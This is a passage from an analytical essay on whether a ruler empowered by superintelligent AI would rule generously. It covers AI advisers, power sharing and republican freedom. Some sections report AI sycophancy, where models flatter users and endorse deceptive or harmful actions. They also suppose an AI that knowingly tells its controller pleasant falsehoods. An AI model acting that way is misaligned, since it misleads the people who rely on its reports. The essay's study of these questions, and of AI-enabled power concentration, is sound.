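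Ambition mattered as well as fear. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) found that provincial leaders took more grain from peasants when they had stronger career reasons to impress Beijing. A leader's political rank alone accounted for about 17% of the variation in famine deaths.

### Whether obedient AI would tell the truth

Training can make an AI adviser flatter a ruler, even though it wouldn't fear arrest or hope for a seat on the Central Committee. Companies often ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the answers people like. Because people like to hear that they are right, this rewards flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

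In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that praised absurd business plans and encouraged users' anger. The company withdrew it within days and later explained that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the test scores looked good.

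Myra Cheng and colleagues measured the problem across eleven leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 2,400 people, those who received flattering advice about a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering AI more. This counts against Herd's second step, because a ruler who wanted to become kinder would often have to admit that he had wronged somebody.

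An adviser can also mislead without saying anything false. In an experiment by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule about number sequences with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted the person's current guess. People who instead saw examples drawn at random from all sequences that obeyed the rule discovered it about five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

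Flattery can make a ruler overconfident in bad plans. Suppose half of a ruler's plans are good. An honest adviser approves 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones, so a plan it approves has a 90% chance of being good. A flatterer approves 90% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones, so a plan it approves has only a 53% chance of being good. A ruler who mistakes the flatterer for the honest adviser will think that chance is 90%.

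Herd agrees that current AI is highly sycophantic but expects the problem to shrink. A superintelligence has to distinguish truth from imagination to invent things and plan well, so Herd thinks one that flattered people without knowing it would be a weak superintelligence. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic replies in fewer than 6% of tests designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%.

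Still, Herd's argument concerns only accidental flattery. China's provincial officials knew about the famine and reported good harvests anyway, and an AI could likewise have an accurate picture while telling its controller something more pleasant. Users may also ask for flattery. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so many people complained about losing the older model's warmth that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

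Even a truthful AI would influence the ruler by what it chose to mention. The commenter who imagined the three-year-old noted that an AI could keep pointing out contradictions in the ruler's views, or could tell him, correctly, that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism or Scientology. An AI that steadily encouraged kindness would be acting partly on its own moral values, so Herd's hopeful picture may depend on an adviser that isn't purely obedient.

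### Whether rulers want an honest adviser

cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept an adviser that argued with him. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, cousin_it argues, and an AI yes-man would let a ruler drift into a world of his own, where other people came to seem less important or less real. cousin_it's evidence is the American government's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026.

The Defense Department wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in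 Washington declined to suspend a related order.

The dispute is good evidence that governments don't want a private company to limit what they do with AI. Officials argued that elected leaders and the law should set those limits. Someone who wants honest advice could reasonably hold that view, and nobody in the dispute asked for a model that would hide bad news. So the dispute gives more support to cousin_it's claim that rulers will choose obedient AI than to the claim that they will choose flattering AI.

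Rulers who can lose power have a reason to want accurate information, just as generals want accurate maps because they can lose battles. Khrushchev's colleagues brought up the Ryazan meat fraud when they removed him from office in 1964, and Mao lost much of his influence for several years after the Great Leap famine. A ruler whose power was fully secure could keep his position however wrong he was about his subjects' lives, so he would want the truth only if he was curious or cared about them.

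## One ruler, a small group or many

A lone ruler can stay wrong about his subjects' lives forever because he has no equals to correct him. If thousands or millions of people shared his power, they could correct one another. They might also spend far more of the world's wealth on other people, even if none of them were kinder than he was.

### Nobles, peasants and a tax

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses an imaginary kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants to show how this could happen. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. He cares as much about all the peasants together as about himself, so he cares about each peasant a millionth as much as himself. Well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble.

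A noble who gives away one coin loses 1 and, by his own values, gains 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01, so he keeps the coin. But if he votes for a tax that takes one coin from every noble, he still loses only 1, while the peasants receive 1,000 coins, which he values at 10. He and every other noble therefore vote for the tax.

If the kingdom shares the proceeds equally, the nobles most prefer an income tax of about 45%. At that rate, the nobles and the peasants have equal total incomes, and each peasant has 5.5 times as much as before. The nobles would still slightly prefer a 90% tax to no tax.

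Christiano calls things like the relief of the peasants' poverty *moral public goods*. Many people want them for moral reasons, but few would pay for them alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he gained equally from the relief of poverty whoever paid for it, so people might all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did". Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who thought that if nearly everyone wanted the hungry fed, some generous person would feed them without the state's help.

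In the kingdom example, a king who seized all the income and had the same concerns as a noble would also leave the peasants with half of it. The peasants do badly only when a thousand nobles each decide alone, so the example doesn't show that one ruler would be worse than many. The king is generous because his own wants become less pressing as he gets richer, as in the simpler formulas for dividing a fortune.

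### Forethought's three calculations

In the Forethought paper, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor ask what happens if some selfish wants never fade. They give everyone the same satisfaction formula:

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x* is spending on basic goods for oneself, such as food, shelter and luxuries. *y* is spending on things that only their owner values, such as copies of oneself or a colony that follows one's own customs. *g* is spending on things that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Total wealth is $100 trillion.

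An extra dollar adds 1/(2√*x*) to satisfaction if spent on basics, 0.025 if spent on private projects, and 5 × 10⁻¹² if spent on shared goods. Only the gain from basics falls as spending rises.

Suppose one ruler owns everything. He buys basics until another dollar of them adds no more than a dollar of private projects:

1/(2√*x*) = 0.025, so *x* = $400

He spends the rest on private projects. He never buys shared goods, because a dollar spent on them always adds 5 billion times less.

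If 10 billion people own $10,000 each and decide alone, they all reason as the ruler did. Each spends $400 on basics, $9,600 on private projects and nothing on shared goods.

Now suppose that the 10 billion people decide together. For every dollar one person gives up, everyone else gives one up too, so each person's dollar comes with $10 billion of shared goods. To that person, this is worth

10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05

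which is twice as much as a dollar of private projects. Nobody buys private projects any more. People also stop buying basics sooner, when 1/(2√*x*) reaches 0.05, at $100 each. They put the other $9,900 into shared goods.

| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
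| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Deciding together raises each person's satisfaction from 260 to 505 without making anyone less selfish. But a group of fewer than 5 billion people would still spend nothing on shared goods, because each person values a dollar of private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar of shared goods. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

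A ruler with these wants has some goodwill but gives nothing, although Herd expects slight goodwill to be enough. But in the formula, the first dollar of help counts no more than the trillionth, whereas most people care much more about saving someone from starvation than about adding one more happy civilisation. A real ruler might therefore feed everyone on Earth and still keep the galaxies for himself. The calculation is a better guide to who would benefit from distant galaxies, which is mainly what MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor have in mind.

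### Why people might need a tax

Everyone in the third case would like to cheat, because someone who kept all their money while the others paid would have a satisfaction of 755 instead of 505. If everyone did this, they would all be back at 260.

MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor at first hoped that people with superintelligent help could solve this by signing contracts. They tested a contract under which each of 1,000 people pays $1 towards a shared good if at least 90% of them sign. Each person values a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent, so a successful contract would leave each signer the equivalent of about $8 better off. But each hopes that enough others will sign without them, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who care a thousandth as much, each would get $900 of value for $1, but the contract would almost never succeed.

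A contract that took effect only if everyone signed would remove the temptation to leave a shared good to others, but one person could block it by refusing. People with advanced technology might also alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Social pressure works in a village but probably not among billions of strangers.

Forethought favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. If millions of independent owners controlled their own galaxies and no government could tax them, they might do no more for others than a dictator would.

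### Where the argument fails

Dividing power among more people doesn't change how much goes to shared goods if everyone always spends a fixed percentage of their money on others. If that percentage is 1% and there is $100 trillion in total, shared goods get $1 trillion whether one person owns everything or 10 billion people do, and an agreement to give together adds nothing. Forethought thinks most people today behave this way, because they rarely give a larger percentage when they learn that charities do more good than they had thought. Americans' steady giving of 2% of national output to charity also fits this pattern.

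If private wants fade gradually, one ruler can be more generous than many people who each decide alone. He has only one person's wants to satisfy, so he runs out of good private uses for his money sooner than 10 billion people do. Under the formulas of this kind in the Forethought paper, people who decide together still give the most, followed by a lone ruler and then people who decide alone.

A lone ruler can even produce the best outcome if private wants stop completely at some point, which is close to what Herd assumes. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of wealth, and each powerful person wants one unit for personal use before spending anything on others. A lone ruler keeps one and spends 999 on shared goods. A hundred people who care too little about shared goods to give up any of their own unit keep 100 and spend 900, even if they can make binding agreements. So the cases for sharing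 power and for trusting one ruler both depend partly on whether people's private wants ever run out.

A lone ruler might also believe that a vast universe contains many beings who reason as he does, so that his own choice is evidence of theirs. If he devoted resources to something they all value, he would then have some reason to think they were doing the same. That could make the choice worthwhile even though he shares power with nobody on Earth.

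People who cooperate may also choose a bad goal. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor say a large group might agree to fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers. They also imagine a nationalist who values a unit of private projects at 1, a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01 and a unit of benefit to everyone at 0.0001. Cooperating with a billion compatriots raises the second value to 10 million, while cooperating with all 10 billion people raises the third to only 1 million. The nationalist will therefore cooperate with compatriots, and foreigners will get nothing from the agreement.

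### How many powerholders would be best

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, estimates that the best number of powerholders, meaning people who collectively shape the future, is somewhere between 10,000 and 1 million. The estimate is based only on how a variety of moral views affects the chance of a nearly ideal future, and it assumes that any two powerholders differ as much as two people picked at random.

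Part of the estimate comes from moral public goods. Let a dollar of a person's private good be worth 1 to them and a dollar of the shared good be worth *m*. If *N* people each give up a dollar, each loses 1 and gains *mN*. The agreement is therefore worthwhile only if

*N* ≥ 1/*m*

If *m* is a thousandth, at least a thousand people are needed. The essay's guess is that *m* lies between a millionth and 1, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. On that guess, there is a one in six chance that 10 people are enough and a one in two chance that 1,000 are, while a million are always enough.

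The upper end of the estimate thus depends heavily on the lowest value the author allows for *m*. In the February example, *m* was one five-billionth, and even a million powerholders would have funded nothing. The author doubts such faint concern is common, because it would be hard to distinguish from no concern. People who cared so little about a good everyone valued could probably also make a better deal with a smaller group.

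Another part of the estimate concerns rare people who care a great deal. The author imagines that most powerholders are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in our own galaxy and care little about the others. A few "bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping others, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. A few "rivals" want the same distant galaxies for something incompatible, such as keeping them untouched.

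If powerholders bid for space at an auction, the easygoers compete for the nearby parts and leave the rest cheap. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals of equal wealth, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. Adding powerholders raises the average result until the group is likely to include at least one bodhisattva or rival, and after that it makes no difference to the average.

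The author also considers "destroyers", any one of whom could ruin everything, for example by setting off a disaster that spreads across space. The table shows the average share of value if 1 powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds 1 destroyer in 100,000, a rate within the author's guessed range.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
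| 25 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

A large group is at least as good as a small one unless there are destroyers, in which case the best size is in the tens of thousands. But the author thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage, since the others would probably see the danger and demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system.

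The figures for bodhisattvas are very uncertain too. The author multiplies guesses about what share of people are committed enough to doing good, reflect well enough and start from the right moral intuitions, and gets a range from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. The low percentages for small groups don't mean that people would suffer, because by this measure a pleasant life for everyone in our galaxy is worth almost nothing if the rest of the universe goes to waste.

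A smaller increase in numbers might be enough to improve powerholders' judgement. A dictator can dismiss a subject who criticises him, but would find it harder to dismiss an equal. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one powerholder to between 10 and 100, if they spend time with one another and don't surround themselves with flatterers and flattering AI. Larger groups are also more likely to include somebody with an unusual moral idea that the others would accept if they heard a good argument for it. Forethought expects this second benefit to stop growing at about 10,000 people, because a group that size would probably include somebody who had asked an AI to search through every moral view.

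All things considered, the author's best guess for the ideal number of powerholders is higher than the range of 10,000 to 1 million. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimate ways people often get it and the kind of person who wins it. They also assume that twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good. If more of it adds less and less value, the case for variety probably gets stronger. Even a million powerholders would be only about one person in 8,000, so the range still describes a ruling class, though a rather large one. The range shouldn't count for much as a target, but the reasons for thinking that one person is too few are more robust than the numbers.

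### Whether to give everyone powerful AI

The dispute between Herd and cousin_it over how widely to spread AI also centres on destroyers. Herd doesn't object to wide access to today's models, and thinks the next generation of freely downloadable ones might even help, but does object to spreading AI that can invent new weapons or build better AI. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but this kind of AI would let its owner keep acquiring more. Whoever struck first might defeat everyone else, which would favour the most vicious.

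Defenders would have to keep up with every kind of weapon. If there were 20 kinds, and defenders had an independent 95% chance of keeping up with each, they would have only a 36% chance of keeping up with all of them. Herd thinks the only reliable alternative is to watch every workshop and computer closely enough to stop people from making such weapons. But whoever ran that surveillance would hold the concentrated power that wide access was meant to prevent.

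cousin_it replies that defences advance too. When someone's AI invents a weapon, other people's AI can work on a defence, and governments will have better AI than either. Large weapons are also easier to detect and stop. cousin_it doubts that technology has made mass killing easier for small groups, since only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons and powerful countries could always kill on a huge scale. What ordinary people would get from their own AI is some ability to resist the powerful and look after themselves. cousin_it admits that someone might still invent a weapon nobody could stop, but considers the danger from a few overlords much more certain.

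Herd's point about needing to win everywhere is strong, though the 36% is probably too pessimistic, because better detection would help against many weapons at once. cousin_it's reply relies partly on governments having the best AI. As Herd observes, a government whose AI could stop every attack could also crush any citizen with weaker AI. Widespread AI might still make oppression harder, as widespread gun ownership arguably does, but a ruler with an army of machines could easily manage it anyway.

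cousin_it also argues that sharing power has usually helped the people it affects, as when famines on the old scale ended in independent India. But independence gave Indians votes and a free press, not private weapons that could threaten the state. The example gives better support for letting people share control of a government's AI than for giving each of them a powerful AI of their own.

Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, separates these two proposals. Dickens worries that if a majority controlled a single superintelligence, it could force everyone else to live as it wished. People with their own AI could protect their own interests. But somebody would have to build a superintelligence first and then choose to give it away. Dickens suggests a gradual way round this problem:

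1. Give everyone an AI assistant that is clever but falls short of superintelligence.
2. Build a slightly better one, which must not be good enough to defeat all the older ones combined.
3. Give everyone the new one, and repeat.

A developer who kept the new model would then risk a fight it couldn't win. This holds only if each improvement is small. Suppose a developer owns 1% of the world's computers, and its new model makes each of them 20 times as effective as anyone else's. The rest of the world is still about five times as strong as the developer. If the developer secretly makes another improvement of the same size, it becomes about four times as strong as everyone else combined.

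Dickens gives the plan a 1–10% chance of working, and doubts that it would help if attack were easier than defence. The plan would require a binding treaty to slow AI down, monitoring of computer chips and a way to shut down data centres remotely. Countries that could agree to all this could probably agree to pause AI development, which Dickens would prefer.

Even successfully giving many people access to superintelligent AI would leave some risks. Superintelligent agents with different goals might threaten one another with torture and sometimes carry out the threats. Wide access would also do little for anyone who can't use an AI. Dickens points out that no factory-farmed chicken will have a superintelligent assistant, so animals would still depend on people's goodwill, just as people would depend on a lone ruler's.

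A commenter on the debate between Herd and cousin_it proposed letting most people use a powerful AI without letting anyone control it. AI companies already sell access to strong models while blocking some dangerous uses. The commenter would keep that arrangement but have the public choose the restrictions, and would make it much harder for the company, hackers or a head of state to take over the AI. This addresses part of each side's worry. The commenter half-seriously suggested putting the computers on the Moon to deal with the proposal's weak point, which is whoever guards them.

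Herd prefers that only a few people hold power partly because the more people race to build advanced AI, the more chances there are for one of them to lose control of it. This reason is unrelated to how kind rulers are. Without that danger, Herd would be undecided about whether few or many people should hold power.

### A small group

Herd thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one ruler. If the group's AI combined the members' wishes, and no member could gain by plotting against the others, one member's extreme values would have little influence.

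Whether a group would be safer than a single ruler depends on how it makes decisions. Herd guesses that about 5% of people who run AI projects have more sadism than empathy. If nine people who run AI projects shared control, and their characters were independent, the chance that at least five were sadists in this sense would be about 1 in 30,000, so majority voting would nearly remove the danger. But if any member could act alone, the group would be much more dangerous than a single ruler, because the chance that at least one of the nine was a sadist would be 37%, compared with 5% for one person.

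The nine might instead divide the world, with each ruling one part as they liked. The expected share of the world under a sadist would then be 5%, the same as with one ruler. Dividing the world makes it more likely that at least some people suffer, though less likely that everyone does. A group reduces expected cruelty only if its members can stop one another.

Even majority voting protects people much less if the members are alike. If a leader picks eight friends with the same character, the risk stays close to 5%. Forethought considers this a serious weakness of its own models for small groups, because people who seize power together are likely to be close colleagues from similar backgrounds. Nine decent people who shared a moral blind spot would also be unlikely to notice it.

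How a group forms therefore matters as well as its size. Forethought suggests that a joint takeover by an AI company and government officials might bring together more varied views than a takeover by either alone. Stefan Torges's *Paths to extreme power concentration* counts any ruling group of fewer than 25 people as small, and one of the possible routes to control it lists is a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states. Such leaders would probably disagree more than the directors of one company, and each would have reason to watch the others. But they would also be more likely to fall out, which could restart the competition that makes rulers dangerous.

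In Forethought's model, a small group also misses out on most of the gains from cooperation. Twenty-four people would fund a moral public good together only if each valued a dollar spent on it at least a twenty-fourth as much as a dollar spent on their own projects. People who valued it less might protect one another from the worst member and still give nothing to anyone outside the group.

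## Whether generous rule is still domination

Suppose a ruler or a small ruling group keeps all the power but always gives everyone else a good life. Whether this would still be a catastrophe depends on what freedom is and how much freedom matters when people are already happy.

### The slave of a kindly master

In the Persuasion interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, the political philosopher describes a Roman slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can do almost anything he likes. The Romans still considered him unfree, because he could do these things only while his master allowed it. Pettit agrees, and defines freedom as *non-domination*, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices at will.

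In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with you if they remove one of your options, attach a penalty to it, mislead you about it or credibly threaten to do any of these. Someone who can do this more or less as they please dominates you, even if they never do it. Being dominated in this way is a serious complaint when it concerns the *basic liberties*, the choices people need in order to live well in their society, such as speaking their minds or changing jobs. Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

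The rival account defines freedom as *non-interference*, so the slave is free as long as his master leaves him alone. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, defends a version of this account and accepts that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a great deal of freedom. He argues that how far a government interferes with people is a separate question from who governs them. Berlin compares a free person's options to open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, replies that open doors are worth much less if a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes.

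American colonists had a similar complaint in 1766. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax they hated, but declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes. Pettit writes that Parliament was only proving to be "a kindly boss".

A master can also control a slave without doing anything. As *Digital Domination* (2025) points out, a slave will probably do what suits his master because he expects the master to step in otherwise. A ruler's subjects might likewise avoid joking about him, even if he has never punished anyone for it.

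Philosophers who understand freedom as non-interference, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, can explain much of this by the risk of future interference. A master who might interfere tomorrow already makes the slave's freedom less secure today. If a ruler has a 1% chance each year of turning against his subjects, there is about a 40% chance that he will do so within 50 years, which is reason enough to want him out of power.

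The two accounts give different answers when that chance falls to zero. Pettit thinks people then have no reason to worry about what the ruler is likely to do, but can still object to what he has the power to do. Their complaint is weaker than a slave's, since a real slave could never be sure how his master would treat him. It still has some force, because the subjects would be like Hume's weaker creatures, who could hope for gentle treatment but had no rights.

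### Mill on the good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill attacks the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He first points out that the despot would also have to know what was happening in every district and pick the best people for every post, all in a 24-hour day. He then grants the despot these abilities for the sake of argument. An honest superintelligent adviser might actually provide them.

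Mill's main objection is to what good despotism does to the subjects:

1. Few people will take the trouble to think about public questions if their conclusions can't affect anything.
2. People come to care about what they act on, so those who can do nothing for their country stop caring about it.
3. They turn to private comfort and amusement, and their abilities shrink to match.
4. The nation declines and may fall to a stronger despot or a more vigorous neighbour.

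He even thinks that in an advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one. By his account, Augustus's mild rule left the Romans too feeble to resist Tiberius, who was much worse.

The last step wouldn't apply to a sole ruler with no neighbours and an army of machines. The other steps are less certain than Mill suggests. Berlin objects that the link between freedom and strong character is at best empirical, and that strict communities such as the Calvinists of Scotland produced plenty of independent people. Mill himself admits that ordinary business keeps some intelligence alive. People who are rich and educated could still run theatres, argue about physics and bring up children. If they let an AI decide those things too, they might well lose the ability to decide, but that could also happen in a democracy.

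Hong Kong is a fair test of Mill's argument. Under British rule it had no elected legislators until 1985 and no directly elected ones until 1991. Its people did have a free press and considerable private freedom, and by the mid-1990s they were about as rich as the British. They did not become passive under these conditions. In 1989 as many as a million people marched in support of the protesters in Beijing, and in 2003 about half a million marched against a proposed security law, which the government then shelved. Hong Kong's governors were never absolute rulers, because they answered to an elected government in London. But Hong Kong still shows that people can go without a vote for generations and care about politics.

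Mill also makes almost the opposite prediction, that any education that turns people into more than machines will eventually make them want to control their own affairs. A despot who allowed free discussion and local self-government would remove many of the evils of despotism, but public opinion would sooner or later go against him. He could then give way, and so stop being a despot, or put the opposition down. If he did neither, Mill thought, he would lose in the end.

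For rich, educated subjects, this second prediction seems more likely than passivity. But Mill's confidence that the people would win depends on the ruler needing them. A ruler with obedient machines could put down the opposition or ignore it indefinitely.

Mill allowed exceptions that such a ruler could invoke. He accepted temporary dictatorship in an emergency, if the dictator used it to remove obstacles to freedom. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, also defended despotism over "barbarians" in *On Liberty* (1859), if it aimed to improve them. A ruler with a superintelligent adviser might apply this second exception to everyone else.

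### Whether welfare is enough

The opposing view is that what matters is how well people's lives go. If the ruler keeps everyone healthy, rich and happy, it is hard to name anyone who is worse off. Herd adds that people like to feel they have a say, but that even in a democracy they don't have much say and don't feel that they do.

Herd is right about any single voter. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. By Mill's reasoning, someone with so little influence has hardly more reason to study politics than a despot's subject does. Mill's remedy was to have ordinary citizens serve on juries and in local offices, where one person can make a difference.

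But taking away everyone's vote is very different from taking away one person's, because voters together regularly dismiss governments, though no single voter can. This power protects people from rulers who neglect them, as Sen argued about famine. People don't need that protection if the ruler really does stay generous, so supposing this already removes the best practical argument for elections.

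It is unclear whether people miss the vote for its own sake. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) found that Swiss residents were happier in cantons where citizens voted directly on more laws, and that foreigners, who couldn't vote, benefited less. David Dorn and three colleagues (2008) found no robust link between direct democracy and happiness after accounting for differences in language and religion between cantons. If happiness is all that matters, losing the vote may do people very little harm.

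Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) suggests a better answer to Herd. Kolodny thinks people object to being someone else's inferior. A voter with a tiny share of influence can still say that nobody has a larger one, at least where elections are roughly equal, but a ruler's subject can't, however well the ruler treats her. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, power makes someone an inferior when the powerful person uses or welcomes it, or when the weaker person feels fear or gratitude because of it. On this view, Herd's compulsory weekly holiday in the ruler's honour would matter a great deal, because it would require everyone to act out their lower rank.

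Pettit thinks this gets the priorities wrong. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, Pettit argues, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well-meaning and regretting his power. But Nora would still need his permission to live as she liked.

Another defence of a generous ruler appeals to his better judgement. Rost (2026) examines this defence in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, where the ruler is a superintelligent AI that governs people directly. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps you do what you already have good reason to do. You need to be able to judge its record, even if you can't follow its reasoning. Rost doubts that people could judge the record of an AI so much cleverer than they are.

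The same doubt applies to a human ruler who relies on such an AI. His subjects would know whether they were well fed, but perhaps not whether he had kept them from a much better life. Rost also cites David Estlund's point that knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. A doctor may know which pills would help you and still have no right to make you take them.

None of this shows that freedom must always come before welfare. In an exchange published with *Response to Eric MacGilvray's Review of The Well-Ordered Republic*, MacGilvray objects that Pettit gives non-domination strict priority over other political values. Berlin accepts that a hungry person may need boots or medicine more than liberty, and that it can be right to give up some freedom to relieve misery, but he insists that this is still a loss of freedom. People could reasonably choose a generous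 ruler over famine, as long as they recognized that he had not made them free.

### Whether fellow citizens dominate one another too

If power alone makes people unfree, perhaps nobody has ever been free. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) imagines a slave with three kind masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two together are. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because he does as he likes only while they all choose to let him, and he would be wise to keep them happy.

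Everyone who lives among other people is in this position, since enough neighbours acting together could overpower anyone. Simpson uses this to pose a dilemma for Pettit. If citizens can't act together, they can't control the state, so the state dominates them. If they can act together, they could also attack any one citizen, so they dominate each other.

Lovett and Pettit reject the argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019). Pettit's latest reply depends on what a group is organised to do. Citizens can control a government because elections, courts and protests give each of them a known role, but they have no such plan for attacking one person. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions by following the rules of the road together, but those rules don't give them a way to gang up on cyclists. In Pettit's view, a group that might organise itself to attack someone is a possible but not yet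 actual source of domination.

This works for drivers but less well for majorities. Voters who can elect a parliament can elect one that promises to persecute a minority, and mobs have often organised without a constitution. Simpson gives the example of a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who takes water from a village well that higher castes also use. If the villagers have all come to reject caste, he is safe, but only because their beliefs have changed. If a kindly master's goodwill doesn't make his slave free, it is hard to see why the villagers' goodwill makes the Dalit free. Pettit can answer that the villagers no longer expect one another to join an attack, but this too depends on what they believe.

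Simpson concludes that a free society always needs some civic virtue. That seems right, but it doesn't make a generous ruler as safe as decent neighbours. Several neighbours would have to turn cruel together, as would several members of a small ruling group that votes, whereas a single ruler can change his mind without anyone else's agreement.

### A ruler who wants to improve people

cousin_it worries about a well-meaning ruler who imposes an ideology or religion, and gives the examples of conversion therapy for gay people and the "New Soviet Man". The second was the selfless, collective-minded citizen that Soviet leaders hoped to create. Their programme brought real benefits. Among people aged 9 to 49, literacy rose from 57% in 1926 to 87% in 1939. The same government closed nearly all of the country's churches and punished people for teaching religion to children.

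A ruler can be very generous, spending a fortune on schools and sincerely wanting everyone to flourish, and still lack restraint because he overrides what people want for their own lives. Berlin explains how a kind person can come to do this. It may sometimes be fair to say that someone doesn't know what is good for them, but it is much more dangerous to say that their "real" self has already chosen it. The ruler can then dismiss every protest as coming from a false self, and believe he is freeing people while he bullies them.

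Pettit and defenders of non-interference would both condemn this ruler. Someone who cares only about welfare has to judge by the results, and the results of conversion therapy are bad. In 2009, an American Psychological Association task force found that it was unlikely to change anyone's orientation and carried some risk of harm.

But a superintelligent AI might find a painless and effective way to change people. If they were happy afterwards and glad of the change, it would still be objectionable under a theory that counts what they wanted beforehand, but not under one that counts only happiness. Herd thinks basically good rulers would probably leave thought and speech free, because controlling people's minds directly seems obviously evil. That is plausible for mind control, but a ruler who set every child's curriculum might not think of it as control.

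### A ruler who gives wealth but no vote

Suppose the ruler is both generous and restrained: he makes everyone a millionaire and lets them believe, say and do what they like, but never holds an election. People who define freedom as non-interference would call his subjects free, and anyone who cares only about welfare should be satisfied. Pettit would still call the subjects dominated, since the ruler could take away their wealth and liberties whenever he liked.

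Mill wrote that however much liberty a good despot's subjects enjoy, they hold it "on sufferance". Hong Kong shows why this matters. Its people kept most of their freedoms for two decades after Britain handed the territory to China in 1997. But in 2020 Beijing imposed a sweeping security law, and the following year it cut the number of directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90.

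Pettit's remedy includes voting, but it also requires that a state be unable to pen people in, single them out for worse treatment or choose its laws without regard to what they think. If it builds a prison near your home, you should have good reason to think this was tough luck and not ill will. An unelected ruler could partly meet these conditions by treating everyone alike and letting independent courts overrule him. Even philosophers sympathetic to Pettit disagree about what else such a ruler must do. *Response to Frank Lovett's Review of Liberal Freedom* discusses whether, in special cases, denying people a political voice could be compatible with reducing domination.

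The right to leave would be worth little if one person ruled the whole world. Courts would protect people only if the ruler's machines obeyed the judges even against his orders. He could order the machines to refuse any future command to harm people or take away their freedoms, and make that order impossible for him to cancel. If it worked, his subjects would no longer depend on his goodwill for their basic liberties, but he would have given up his unlimited power. He would also have to let someone else correct the order if it was badly worded, and choosing that person or group would raise the question of self-government again.

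If he keeps his power, his restraint may last only until his subjects ask to share that power. He can refuse and let them go on complaining, which requires patience but no cruelty. If he arrests the organisers of their campaign, he has stopped showing restraint, even if he goes on paying everyone, including the prisoners' families.
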